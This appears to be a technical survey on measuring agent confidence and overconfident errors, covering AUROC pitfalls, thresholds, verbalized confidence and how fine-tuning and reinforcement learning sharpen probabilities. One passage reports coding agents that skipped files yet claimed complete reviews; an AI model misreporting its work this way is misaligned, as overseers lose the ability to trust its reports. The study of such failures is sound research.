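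Random errors in the correctness labels affect all confidence scores alike on average. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that label errors that correlate with the score can bias the result in either direction. Its main example is length. Some automatic measures of correctness favour short answers, and so does sequence probability, so the two agree for a reason unrelated to truth. Token count was a competitive confidence score under those measures, but it ranked last when correctness was labelled by judge models, which agreed better with human annotators.

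Ilia and Aziz found that bad labels tend to lower the measured AUROC of the best confidence scores most. For one 7-billion-parameter model answering trivia questions, the best of seven scores had an AUROC of 0.82 under human labels and the worst had 0.67. Under the judges that agreed least with people, the best score's average AUROC fell to 0.71 and the worst score's rose to 0.96.

A judge that tends to make the same mistakes as the agent is the most worrying kind for overconfident errors. Suppose the two errors in the ten-action example have scores of 0.90 and 0.99, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. If the judge also thinks a broken item warrants refunding the whole order, it may mark the error at 0.99 as correct. The test set then contains one error, at 0.90, and the AUROC rises to 1 because the most overconfident error is counted as a correct action.

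Choosing the labelling method after seeing the results can also make a confidence score look better than it is. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested this by picking, for each score, the correctness measure that gave it the best result. Perplexity then ranked among the top three methods on 44% of datasets, compared with 12.5% when they averaged over several judges. They recommend averaging the AUROC over several judges; using four roughly halved the spread of the estimate.

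### What a sound test needs

The number of errors matters more than the number of actions. With two errors among ten actions, AUROC is computed from sixteen comparisons, and moving one error in the ranking changes it a lot. Bouchard and Chauhan's intervals had a median half-width of 0.10 even with at least 20 successes and 20 failures, which is wide enough to make a useless score hard to tell from a fairly good one. An agent that gets one call in fifty wrong has to produce 5,000 labelled calls to yield 100 errors. Adding hard cases produces errors sooner, but the test's error rate then no longer matches the one in deployment, so the calibration and precision measured in the test don't apply there.

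Bootstrap intervals show how uncertain a measured result is. The tester draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, recomputes the measure, repeats this a few thousand times, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of results. Actions from one trajectory aren't independent, so the tester should draw whole trajectories. The tester should also refit anything fitted to the data in every draw. When Lin and colleagues did that for their recalibrated score, the upper end of the interval for its ECE rose from 0.076 to 0.133. To compare two scores, the tester should compute the difference in the measure within each draw, because both scores are then tested on the same easy and hard cases.

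The score should then be compared with simple baselines. One is the number of tokens in the action, since a summed NLL may only be measuring length. Another is the confidence the agent states when asked, which is available even where log-probabilities are not. A third is position in the task, which is easy to compute. On HotpotQA, the agent's stated probability of success reached an AUROC of 0.591, and a baseline that used only the step number reached 0.562, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A baseline that also used the total number of steps scored higher than every other estimate, at 0.645. Most runs that hit the step limit had failed, but the total isn't known until a run ends, so this baseline can't be used to monitor a run in progress.

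A threshold, a recalibration curve or a choice between mean and worst token should be chosen using one set of tasks and tested on another. For a fine-tuned agent, the test tasks must also lie outside the fine-tuning data, because training has already lowered the NLL on that data. Splitting by individual call isn't enough, because two calls from the same conversation can land on opposite sides of the split, and the test then partly measures memory.

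Finally, the tester should decide before looking at the labels whether a higher score predicts success or failure. Bouchard and Chauhan report an AUROC of 0.23 for the first action's sequence probability in one model on telecom support tasks, which means that failed tasks tended to have higher scores than successful ones. Flipping the score's sign gives 0.77, but a flip chosen after looking at the labels is a fitted parameter and needs to be tested on fresh data.

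### Reference-action NLL as a measure of agent quality

These tests measure whether a score can pick out one agent's wrong actions. Likelihood could also be used to compare agents without running them. An evaluator would use teacher forcing to compute each model's average NLL on the reference actions in correct trajectories, then prefer the model with the lower average. In *IQuest-Q1* (2026), IQuest Research tracks a model in training this way, as a complement to task tests. It computes bits per byte (the NLL in base-2 units divided by the length of the text in bytes) on held-out agent trajectories.

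The best-known warning against relying on likelihood alone comes from *Fine-Tuning Web Agents*, a 2024 NeurIPS workshop paper by Caccia, Thakkar and colleagues. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on successful runs by two larger models and tested it on MiniWoB, a set of toy web pages, and WorkArena, a set of office tasks on a commercial platform. During training, they tracked task success and the likelihood the model assigned to the expert trajectories.

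The likelihood a model assigned to expert behaviour did not track its performance as an agent. On new variants of WorkArena tasks that the model had trained on, the learning rate that produced the worst predictions of expert behaviour produced the best agent. On tasks absent from training, all the learning rates ended at similar likelihoods, yet one of the models lost the ability to do the tasks on both benchmarks. That model performed best after 5,120 training samples. By 10,240, it had stopped writing out its reasoning, and whenever the task was to change the current user, it began with `click(a324)`, an action copied from the formatting example in its prompt.

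Caccia and colleagues suggest two causes. Fine-tuning may have erased some of the model's earlier reasoning ability. Also, the likelihoods were computed on histories the expert produced, while a running agent has to continue from its own mistakes, which the expert trajectories may never show. The experiment shows that likelihood can improve while success collapses. But it used one small model and two training runs per setting, so it can't establish that likelihood and success are unrelated in general, though one line of the paper comes close to claiming so.

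Mean NLL can also get worse while accuracy improves, simply because of how the mean is calculated. Suppose a model gives the correct action a probability of 0.6 on eight steps out of ten and 0.3 on the other two, where it gives a wrong action a higher probability. Its mean NLL is 0.65. After more training, it gives the correct action a probability of 0.99 on nine steps and 0.001 on the tenth. It now gets nine steps right instead of eight, but its mean NLL rises to 0.70 because the one overconfident error adds 6.9 nats to the total.

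Something similar may explain a later finding in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026). Agents fine-tuned for simulated household and science tasks often kept improving at them after their validation loss had begun to rise, especially on unfamiliar kinds of task. The researchers therefore stopped using that loss to decide when to end training.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls loss on correct coding trajectories a valid proxy because the loss ranked four checkpoints in the same order as a measure of the text they generated. But that measure was word overlap with the same reference trajectories, and four checkpoints are very few. The loss also didn't strictly follow the share of first actions aimed at the right file, which is closer to what a user wants.

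In the largest test, *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) scored 100 open-weight models on 500 trajectories from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and then ran the models on other ALFWorld tasks. Predictions of success from a model's mean log-likelihood correlated with actual success at only 0.20, against 0.63 for predictions from its parameter count. Subtracting each model's mean leaves the pattern of which actions it found more or less likely than its own average, and predictions from the models with the most similar patterns reached 0.88. This method needs success rates from other models. It also did less well outside ALFWorld, and on MiniWoB++ parameter count predicted success better. The 500 trajectories came from two of the models and may not all have been correct, so this isn't a pure test of reference-action NLL, but it suggests that averaging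 discards most of the useful information.

A strong correlation between two quantities can mislead if both change with the amount of training data. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) found this with four models that imitate human control of a robot arm. As the number of demonstrations grew from 12 to 200, error on held-out actions fell and success rose. Among checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations, the correlation disappeared. Developers usually need to compare two versions of an agent trained on the same data. For the refund agent, this means running both versions on held-out cases and checking the final balances.

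## What makes an error overconfident

Checking the final balances gives the shop a list of wrong calls. To find out which of them its confidence score would have let through, the shop also needs a threshold. An action with confidence $c_i$ is an overconfident error at threshold τ if

$$Y_i = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad c_i > \tau$$

where $Y_i = 0$ means, as before, that the action is wrong. The tester chooses both the threshold and the score, and either choice can decide whether an error counts. In the thirteen-token refund call, the wrong amount has a probability of 0.90, the whole call has a probability of 0.80, and the length-normalised probability is 0.98. At a threshold of 0.95, the call is an overconfident error only by the length-normalised score.

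### How the count moves with the threshold

Suppose the shop's agent makes 1,000 calls and 100 of them are wrong. (These figures are invented.)

| Threshold | Wrong calls above it | Right calls above it | Share of wrong calls above it | Error rate above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 90 | 890 | 90% | 9.2% |
| 0.80 | 60 | 800 | 60% | 7.0% |
| 0.95 | 30 | 600 | 30% | 4.8% |
| 0.99 | 10 | 300 | 10% | 3.2% |

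The agent and its mistakes are the same in every row, so the number of overconfident errors falls from 90 to 10 only because the threshold changes. A published count therefore means little without its threshold. *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026), which tests whether models can tell that one sentence follows from another, reports 262, 96 and 214 wrong predictions above a threshold of 0.95 for three models. At a threshold of 0.80, all three counts could be higher, and the models might rank differently.

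The rate of overconfident errors also depends on the denominator. The last two columns of the table divide the same errors by different totals, and some studies divide by all answers instead. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) uses all answers as the denominator for the small model that Apple lets developers run on its devices. It found that 67.9% of the model's answers to factual questions were both wrong and given with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100.

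### Poor calibration on average

A well-calibrated agent still makes overconfident errors. If it gives 1,000 calls a confidence of 0.99 and 990 are right, it is perfectly calibrated, but the other ten are overconfident errors at any threshold below 0.99. Conversely, an agent that gives every call a confidence of 0.60 and is right 30% of the time is badly overconfident on average, but makes no overconfident errors at a threshold of 0.70.

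In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) scored an agent's attempts by the length-normalised probability of its final action. A second model computed this probability because the agent's own probabilities were hidden. The score looked good on average because its calibration error was low, but it was nearly useless for single cases because it ranked successful attempts above failed ones little better than chance.

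Training can improve calibration without solving this problem. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an agent trained on simulated household tasks to state, at each step, how likely it was to complete the task. Training reduced its expected calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. From the first step, the agent's confidence helped identify which tasks it would fail, but it was less useful for distinguishing failed from successful attempts at the same task.

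### Errors that repeat on every sample

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines an error as self-consistent if the model gives the same wrong answer under greedy decoding and in all fifteen samples at temperature 0.5. Differently worded answers count as the same if they mean the same thing.

Self-consistency is related to high probability but isn't the same. An answer with probability $p$ appears in all of $k$ independent samples with probability $p^k$. At temperature 1, the refund agent gives its wrong answer, `250`, a probability of 0.90, so fifteen samples would all contain it only 21% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the probability of `250` rises to about 0.99, and all fifteen samples would contain it 88% of the time. Whether this error counts as self-consistent therefore depends largely on the sampling temperature.

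An agent can also repeat an error when no single wording of it is likely, for example if the agent splits its probability equally between `250`, `250.0` and `250.00`.

In practice, though, errors that repeat across samples tend to look confident. Tan and colleagues tested four models on two sets of questions. Sequence probability separated right answers from errors that varied between samples with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.86, but it separated them from repeated, or self-consistent, errors with an AUROC of only 0.46 to 0.63. Larger models made far fewer of the errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

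Newer models also make overconfident errors. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) asked multiple-choice questions about terms with a special meaning in a document, but withheld the definitions. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 questions wrong under greedy choice. On 93 of those, ten further samples at temperature 1 all gave the same wrong answer.

### Confidence stated in words

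An agent can also state how sure it is, but that statement is itself generated text and may not match the probability the agent gave its action. For example, an agent that writes "70% sure" may have given its tool call a probability of 0.99.

A model's stated confidence can also be high for answers that it doesn't repeat, as it often was for the Apple model. That model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100 and had an AUROC of 0.47, so it was useless for finding errors. But when Pandey and colleagues drew five answers to each question and measured their agreement, the AUROC was 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on arithmetic problems. Neither signal worked on the questions about redefined words in Wu and Xiao's study, where agreement between DeepSeek's samples had an AUROC of 0.56 and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.46.

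*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on agents. Three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of substantial programming jobs in real code repositories. A reviewing agent, built on the same model that wrote the patch, then inspected the finished patch and estimated the chance that it was correct. In another condition, the reviewer had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

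| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | Drop after bug hunt, failed tasks | Drop after bug hunt, successful tasks | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 12 points | 11 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 18 points | 5 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 16 points | 8 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

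Having reviewers hunt for bugs cut the share of failed tasks given at least a 70% chance of success from 72% to 45%. In one case, a one-line patch failed after an ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later function would still leave out the new field, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

For GPT, however, the estimates fell by almost the same amount on good patches as on bad ones. There were fewer overconfident errors because all the scores fell, and the reviewer got no better at identifying bad patches. Kaddour and colleagues got a much lower calibration error for GPT by simply rescaling the original estimates. For Gemini and Claude, the larger drop on failed tasks suggests that the bug hunt produced real information, but neither difference was statistically significant, and Gemini had only 22 successes to compare.

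Later studies also find agents overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success on command-line tasks before starting, and their average estimates exceeded their success rates by 13 to 41 percentage points. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that agents' mean stated confidence was 77% halfway through long tasks, but they completed only 31% of them. Their mean confidence was still 65% at the end.

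A model can still be overconfident when asked for a plain yes or no. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a Gemma model asked to check its answers confirmed 98% of the correct ones, but also 68% of the wrong ones. An agent's report that it has finished a task is also weak evidence that it has. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 67.9% of runs, coding agents didn't read all the files they were asked to review. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the final response either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap.

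### Errors made with and without the knowledge

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) set out to find confident errors that a model makes even though it has learned the right answer. They used short trivia and search questions, and looked for cases that passed three checks.

1. The model knows the answer. It has to give the correct answer six times out of six, once under greedy choice and five times in samples at temperature 0.5.
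2. It then gets the same question wrong under greedy choice when the prompt changes. One prompt adds a childlike request for help with a school project. Another describes two students taking a hard test and includes some spelling mistakes.
3. Its certainty in the wrong answer is above a threshold.

They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings. For each measure they chose the threshold that made the fewest mistakes when used to separate right answers from wrong ones:

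$$T^* = \arg\min_t \,\bigl[\,W(t) + R(t)\,\bigr]$$

Here $W(t)$ is the number of wrong answers with certainty above $t$, and $R(t)$ is the number of right answers with certainty below $t$.

This threshold depends heavily on the mix of right and wrong answers. With 900 right calls and 100 wrong ones, the formula gives 0.50 from the four thresholds in the shop's table, and 90% of the errors count as confident. Scaling the right calls down to 100, to match the wrong ones, raises the threshold to 0.95, and only 30% of the errors count. Simhi and colleagues used equal numbers of right and wrong answers because they wanted a strict threshold that wouldn't inflate their result. Between 10% and 40% of the errors made despite knowledge were still above it.

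*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), the successor study, sorts errors by both knowledge and certainty, which gives four combinations. It also uses more ordinary prompts. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when prompted to be truthful and meticulously accurate. Models went wrong in this way on 3–14% of the questions they had answered correctly six times out of six, depending on the model, the questions and the prompt.

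Six correct answers don't prove that the knowledge is available under another prompt, so *HACK* adds a check called steering. The researchers shifted the model's internal activations in a direction associated with correct answers, which supplies no new facts. This corrected 13–21% of the errors on questions the model had seemed to know, compared with 5–7% on questions it had answered wrong all six times. The difference supports the classification, although most errors of both kinds remained.

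Under ordinary prompts, 9–43% of the errors made despite knowledge were above the certainty threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. There were fairly few errors of this kind overall. Among the search questions that Mistral 7B had the knowledge to answer, it got about 9% wrong. About 40% of those errors were confident, so it made confident errors on roughly 4% of the questions in this group.

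Instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, seems to raise the certainty of such errors. About 20% of them reached a first-token probability of 0.5 in the original Mistral, while about 20% reached 0.9 in the tuned version. But with a threshold fitted separately to each model, the share of errors counted as confident rose from 17.6% to 22.4% on trivia and fell from 39.6% to 28.7% on the search questions. A fitted threshold rises with the model's certainty, so it can hide a general increase in certainty.

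Both studies tested models on short-answer questions without tools. They show that a model can be confidently wrong about something it can also get right, but their percentages can't be applied to tool calls.

Models also often make confident errors when they lack the information they need. In Wu and Xiao's tests, adding the missing definition raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 70% to 97%. When the model had to write its own definition from what it already knew, its accuracy was only 71%.

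A model may also have learned something that contradicts its new training data. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, look for such conflicts before fine-tuning starts. They turn each training example into a multiple-choice question, ask the base model, and flag the example according to

$$\mathrm{Error}(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P(y \mid x) > T \text{ and } y \neq y_{\mathrm{SFT}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

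where $y$ is the base model's answer, $y_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the answer in the training data and $T$ is a preset threshold. This is the definition of an overconfident error with the training label in place of the truth. Across four models and four datasets, the conflict rate ranged from 9.3% to 15.2%. The formula trusts the training data, however. If one of the shop's staff refunded the wrong amount in an example conversation, a base model that confidently preferred the correct amount would count as making an error.

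### What a low-confidence flag must miss

The main argument against relying on low confidence to find errors has two premises:

1. The detector flags an action if its confidence is at or below τ, and passes it otherwise.
2. An overconfident error is a wrong action with confidence above τ.
3. **Therefore** the detector passes every overconfident error.

This follows from the definitions, so it needs no experiment to confirm it and would remain true however much the model improved. Wu and Xiao compare such a detector to a teacher who rechecks only the answers where a student hesitated. We do need to measure how many errors are above the threshold and how much more reviewing a higher threshold would require. In the shop's table, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.99 catches 90 errors instead of 40, but the reviewer has to read 690 of 1,000 calls instead of 140.

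A cleverer rule using the same score wouldn't solve this problem, because any rule that uses only the score has to treat two actions with the same score alike. The shop has 10 wrong calls and 300 right ones with scores above 0.99. If the score doesn't separate them within that range, the shop can only check all 310 or pick some at random.

The argument applies to one score at a time, and an error that is confident by one score may not be by another. For example, resampling caught many of the Apple model's errors that its stated confidence had missed. How much a second score helps depends on how often both miss the same errors. In *HACK*, filters based on agreement between samples or on entropy worked well on errors in general but much worse on confident errors the model made despite having the relevant knowledge. Part of that gap arises because the researchers had selected those errors for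 high certainty. But the filters used somewhat different measures from those used in the selection, which suggests that switching to another certainty measure catches only some of these errors.

To find the rest, the shop needs information beyond the agent's confidence. Labels are the most reliable and let the shop compute the reference-action NLL, but they usually come too late to stop a live refund.

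A second model can help if it doesn't make the same mistakes, but the evidence on that is mixed. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error in Tan and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Wu and Xiao found that DeepSeek V4 Flash also missed 78% of the questions GPT-6 Astra got wrong, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were independent. Their measure is looser because it counts any wrong answer, even if the two models' answers differ. The models in that study also lacked the same definitions, and a second model can't make up for a document that neither has read. If the shop's refund policy is missing from both prompts, both models may well answer 250 dollars.

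The agent's hidden states, the internal values from which it computes its logits, may also contain signs of an error that don't appear in its output probabilities.

Finally, the shop can compare the fine-tuned agent with its base model. If the base model gave `250` a probability of 0.10 and the fine-tuned agent gives it 0.90, the jump is a reason to check the call, though the agent's high confidence alone is not. Fine-tuning should also raise the probability of many correct calls, so a jump alone doesn't show that a call is wrong. If the base model already preferred `250`, there may be no jump.

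## How fine-tuning changes the score

A confidence threshold that worked before fine-tuning may not work afterwards, because training changes the probabilities it is applied to. Supervised fine-tuning shifts them towards the frequencies in the example outputs. Reinforcement learning concentrates probability on whichever action earns the most reward, even when the evidence for that action is weak.

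### When supervised fine-tuning calibrates a model

Suppose the shop has 1,000 example conversations that look alike to the model. Staff refunded the whole order in 700 of them and a single item in the other 300. If the model gives the whole-order refund a probability of *p*, its average loss is

$$L(p) = -0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$$

Training on these examples penalises overconfidence. The loss is lowest at *p* = 0.7, where it equals 0.61, and rises to 1.39 at *p* = 0.99, because each single-item refund then has an NLL of 4.6.

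The same holds for any distribution of example outputs *P* and model π:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\bigl[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\bigr] = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \pi)$$

The first term is the entropy of the data, which training can't change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two match. Lowering the NLL therefore moves the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the data. This is maximum likelihood estimation, which Xie and colleagues use to explain why supervised fine-tuning can produce calibrated confidence.

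However, the frequencies reflect what the staff did, including their mistakes. If 50 of the 700 whole-order refunds were wrong, the model still learns a probability of 0.70 for an action that is right 65% of the time.

The argument also depends on having many examples of each situation. Real conversations all differ, and a large model can distinguish them. If a conversation occurs once in the data, the observed frequency of its outcome is 100%, so the loss keeps falling as the model's probability for that outcome approaches 1. Small datasets and repeated passes over the data (epochs) push the probability closer to 1. The loss does not constrain the model's predictions for customer messages unlike any in the training set.

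*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracked these changes in six models fine-tuned for translation, reading comprehension and school maths. From one epoch to the next, the average token log-probability rose on 51–68% of test items, depending on the model and task. The output often didn't improve, though some of those outputs may already have been right. On some datasets, confidence was also slightly higher for items that resembled the training examples, but this resemblance doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

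The amount of data had a less clear effect. Varying the number of training examples from 100 to 2,000, with the number of training steps fixed, significantly changed how well the scores ranked outputs in only 13 of 216 combinations of model, task and score.

### Why reinforcement learning sharpens the probabilities

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the old policy. For a history *h*, the training objective is

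$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\, r(a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a \mid h) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid h)}$$

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the KL divergence from the old policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(a \mid h) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid h)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

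$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. For any two actions, the log-odds change by the difference in reward divided by β:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(b)} + \frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}$$

Suppose the old refund agent gives `250` a probability of 0.6 and `25` a probability of 0.4. The grader wrongly gives `250` a reward of 1 and `25` a reward of 0, and β is 0.2. The odds of `250` over `25` start at 1.5 and grow by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, raising the probability of `250` to 0.996. The NLL of the correct refund, `25`, rises from 0.92 to 5.4.

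If the grader had correctly preferred `25`, the probability of `25` would have risen from 0.4 to 0.990. The formula includes the reward but has no term for whether the reward was correct.

| Penalty β | Probability of `250`, reward gap of 1 | Probability of `250`, reward gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.996 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | above 0.9999 | 0.80 |

Reinforcement learning produces overconfidence even with a perfect grader when the history leaves the answer uncertain. If the whole-order refund is correct in 70% of the 1,000 similar conversations described earlier, supervised fine-tuning would give it a probability of 0.70. With a reward of 1 for a correct refund, the two refunds have average rewards of 0.7 and 0.3. Starting from 0.70 with β at 0.2, reinforcement learning raises the probability to 0.945, but the refund is still correct only 70% of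 the time.

Sharpening the agent's probabilities raises its reward. An agent that samples from the calibrated probabilities is right 58% of the time, compared with 68% for one that samples from the sharpened probabilities. A developer who tracks only the reward will therefore see an improvement.

In practice, training often stops well before this optimum because it runs for a limited number of steps and many algorithms clip each update. But the penalty coefficient can be very small. Xie and colleagues used 0.001, and with that coefficient a reward gap of 0.01 would multiply the odds by about 22,000 at the optimum.

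*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that this kind of training can produce policies that put much of their probability on a single output, and that a reward based only on whether the answer is right encourages models to guess when they are uncertain. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers makes models overconfident in wrong answers.

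DPO sharpens by a similar route. Let Δ be the increase in the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, compared with the frozen copy of the model. The loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma(\beta \Delta), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This loss keeps falling as Δ grows. With β at 0.05, the value in Xie and colleagues' experiment, σ reaches 0.9 only when Δ is about 44 nats. The loss depends on the two responses' relative probabilities, so it doesn't train the model to match either response's absolute probability to that response's chance of being right.

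### Why two studies disagree about supervised fine-tuning

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same 35,000 examples, for 1,600 steps each. For reinforcement learning, they used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at a task and makes the better ones more likely. They then tested the models on seven sets of questions, including trivia, school maths and commonsense reasoning.

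| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

On average, GRPO and DPO both lowered the calibration error, and only DPO lowered the AUROC. These averages support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that both methods degraded the reliability of the model's confidence. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower calibration error to higher accuracy, which is plausible because a model whose confidence is nearly always close to 1 becomes better calibrated whenever it gets more answers right.

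Qwen3-4B had also been trained with GRPO before the experiment began. The experiment therefore shows that supervised fine-tuning can repair a sharpened model and that more reinforcement learning leaves it sharp, but not what reinforcement learning does to a model that starts out calibrated.

Another weakness of the DPO comparison is that the rejected response in every maths and trivia pair was an empty string. These pairs taught the model to prefer a correct answer over no answer, but gave it no wrong answers to learn from. DPO's largest drop in AUROC was on maths, from 0.773 to 0.629.

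The sharpening is clearest when each test's answers are sorted into ten equal groups by confidence. In the second-lowest group on commonsense questions, the GRPO model had an average confidence of 1.000 but an accuracy of 54%, while the supervised model had 0.614 and 61%. Sharpening can also produce underconfidence. In the fifth group on trivia without supporting documents, all three models were right about 45% of the time, but average confidence was 1.000 before fine-tuning, 0.011 after GRPO and 0.457 after supervised fine-tuning.

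*Confident in a Confidence Score* seems to contradict the good result for supervised fine-tuning. It tested twelve confidence scores on six models and three tasks, for 216 combinations, and measured the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) before and after fine-tuning. PRR fell in 112 combinations (43 significantly) and rose in 104 (47 significantly). The paper calls these shifts changes in calibration, although PRR measures ranking.

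That near-even split is misleading, because some scores increase with confidence and others decrease. For BART, a small model, on reading comprehension, the PRR of token log-probability rose by 0.626 and the PRR of token entropy fell by 0.638. High entropy means low confidence, so the fall is also an improvement, but it counts as a loss. Seven of the twelve scores work this way. If all twelve had improved or worsened together with token log-probability, the count would have been 116 falls and 100 rises, close to the published figures.

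After fine-tuning, the ranking by token log-probability alone improved in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task. It improved in 11 of 12 combinations on translation and reading comprehension, but on maths it improved only for the two largest models and got worse for the other four. One possible reason for the decline is that the average log-probability of a worked solution reflects its phrasing as much as its answer.

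Several other differences help to reconcile the studies:

- **The score.** Xie and colleagues' training data included the question "Is this answer correct?" with the right reply, for both good and bad answers. Supervised fine-tuning therefore trained some of the confidence scores directly. In the other study, it trained only the task outputs.
- **The measure.** Xie and colleagues' biggest improvement was in calibration error, which the other study didn't measure.
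- **The starting point.** Qwen3-4B could already do its tasks. *Confident in a Confidence Score* warns that its models' outputs before fine-tuning were often not attempts at the task, so their confidence scores may have meant little.
- **The amount of training.** Xie and colleagues' 1,600 steps amount to about one and a half passes over the data. Some runs in the other study lasted ten epochs, and the PRR could drop by as much as 0.290 from one epoch to the next.

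Fine-tuning can improve how a score ranks outputs and still increase overconfidence. *Confident in a Confidence Score* calls a change relatively overconfident if the model's confidence in a test item rose while the quality of its output fell. Between the first epoch and the end of training, this happened on 51% of Llama 3.1 8B's reading-comprehension items, and the reverse, relative underconfidence, happened on 12%. When the score was token log-probability, five of the six models tended towards relative overconfidence. The exception was Flan-T5, which showed relative underconfidence on 80% of its translations. A score based on disagreement between repeated outputs tended towards underconfidence.

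A shop can't assume that its old score still works after either kind of training. When the researchers fine-tuned the six models on questions about common misconceptions, the AUROC of token probability ended between 0.47 and 0.64. A score that starts out poor can improve and still be too weak to use.

### More confident and less accurate

Supervised fine-tuning can also raise confidence while accuracy falls. In *HyperLens*, Lu, Fan and Xu (2026) measured how early in a language model's stack of layers an output becomes likely. They passed the internal values at a given layer through the model's last few layers and recorded the probability of the leading tokens. On hard tasks, confidence usually stayed low through more of the layers.

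The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on maths, coding, logic and general questions. Confidence generally rose earlier than it had before fine-tuning, but accuracy fell in nearly every test. Llama's accuracy on easy maths problems dropped from 52% to 24%, and Qwen's on easy logic problems dropped from 71% to 44%. Lu and colleagues call this "blind confidence" and suggest that the models learned to skip a necessary period of low confidence.

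Shorter answers explain part of the result. The per-token measure rose for Qwen on maths and code, and only the total over all tokens fell in every case. Llama's total on one set of logic puzzles fell from 1,835 to 8.5, which must be largely because it wrote much less. Lu and colleagues didn't compare right answers with wrong ones, so their study can't show whether confidence became less useful for finding errors.

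Wang and Zhang (2026), in *From Meta-Thought to Execution*, did make that comparison, on maths problems. They compared two training recipes:

1. The standard recipe combined supervised fine-tuning on full solutions with reinforcement learning on the final answer.
2. Their own recipe used supervised fine-tuning on solution plans without numbers, followed by reinforcement learning that also rewarded confidence in correct solutions and penalised it in wrong ones.

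Each solution's confidence is $c = e^{-H_{\max}}$, where $H_{\max}$ is the model's highest entropy at any calculated number in the solution. The figures below give the share of solutions with a confidence above 0.5.

| Model and training | Wrong solutions | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, standard | 24.4% | 20.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, new recipe | 15.3% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, standard | 12.3% | 13.1% |
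| Qwen2.5 7B, new recipe | 10.4% | 16.7% |

After standard training, Llama's wrong solutions were more likely than its correct ones to pass the threshold. After training with the new recipe, the correct ones were more likely to pass. But the counts are of whole solutions with wrong final answers, so they don't show how many individual steps were confidently wrong. The recipes also differed at both stages, so the reversal can't be attributed to the confidence reward alone. In addition, the test used the same confidence measure that the new recipe used in training.

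### What training did to an agent's probabilities

These studies all tested models on single outputs, without tools or an environment that responds. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* tests more directly how training changes an agent's token probabilities. The study trained an agent to state its chance of success, and measured whether the agent's token entropy predicted success before and after training.

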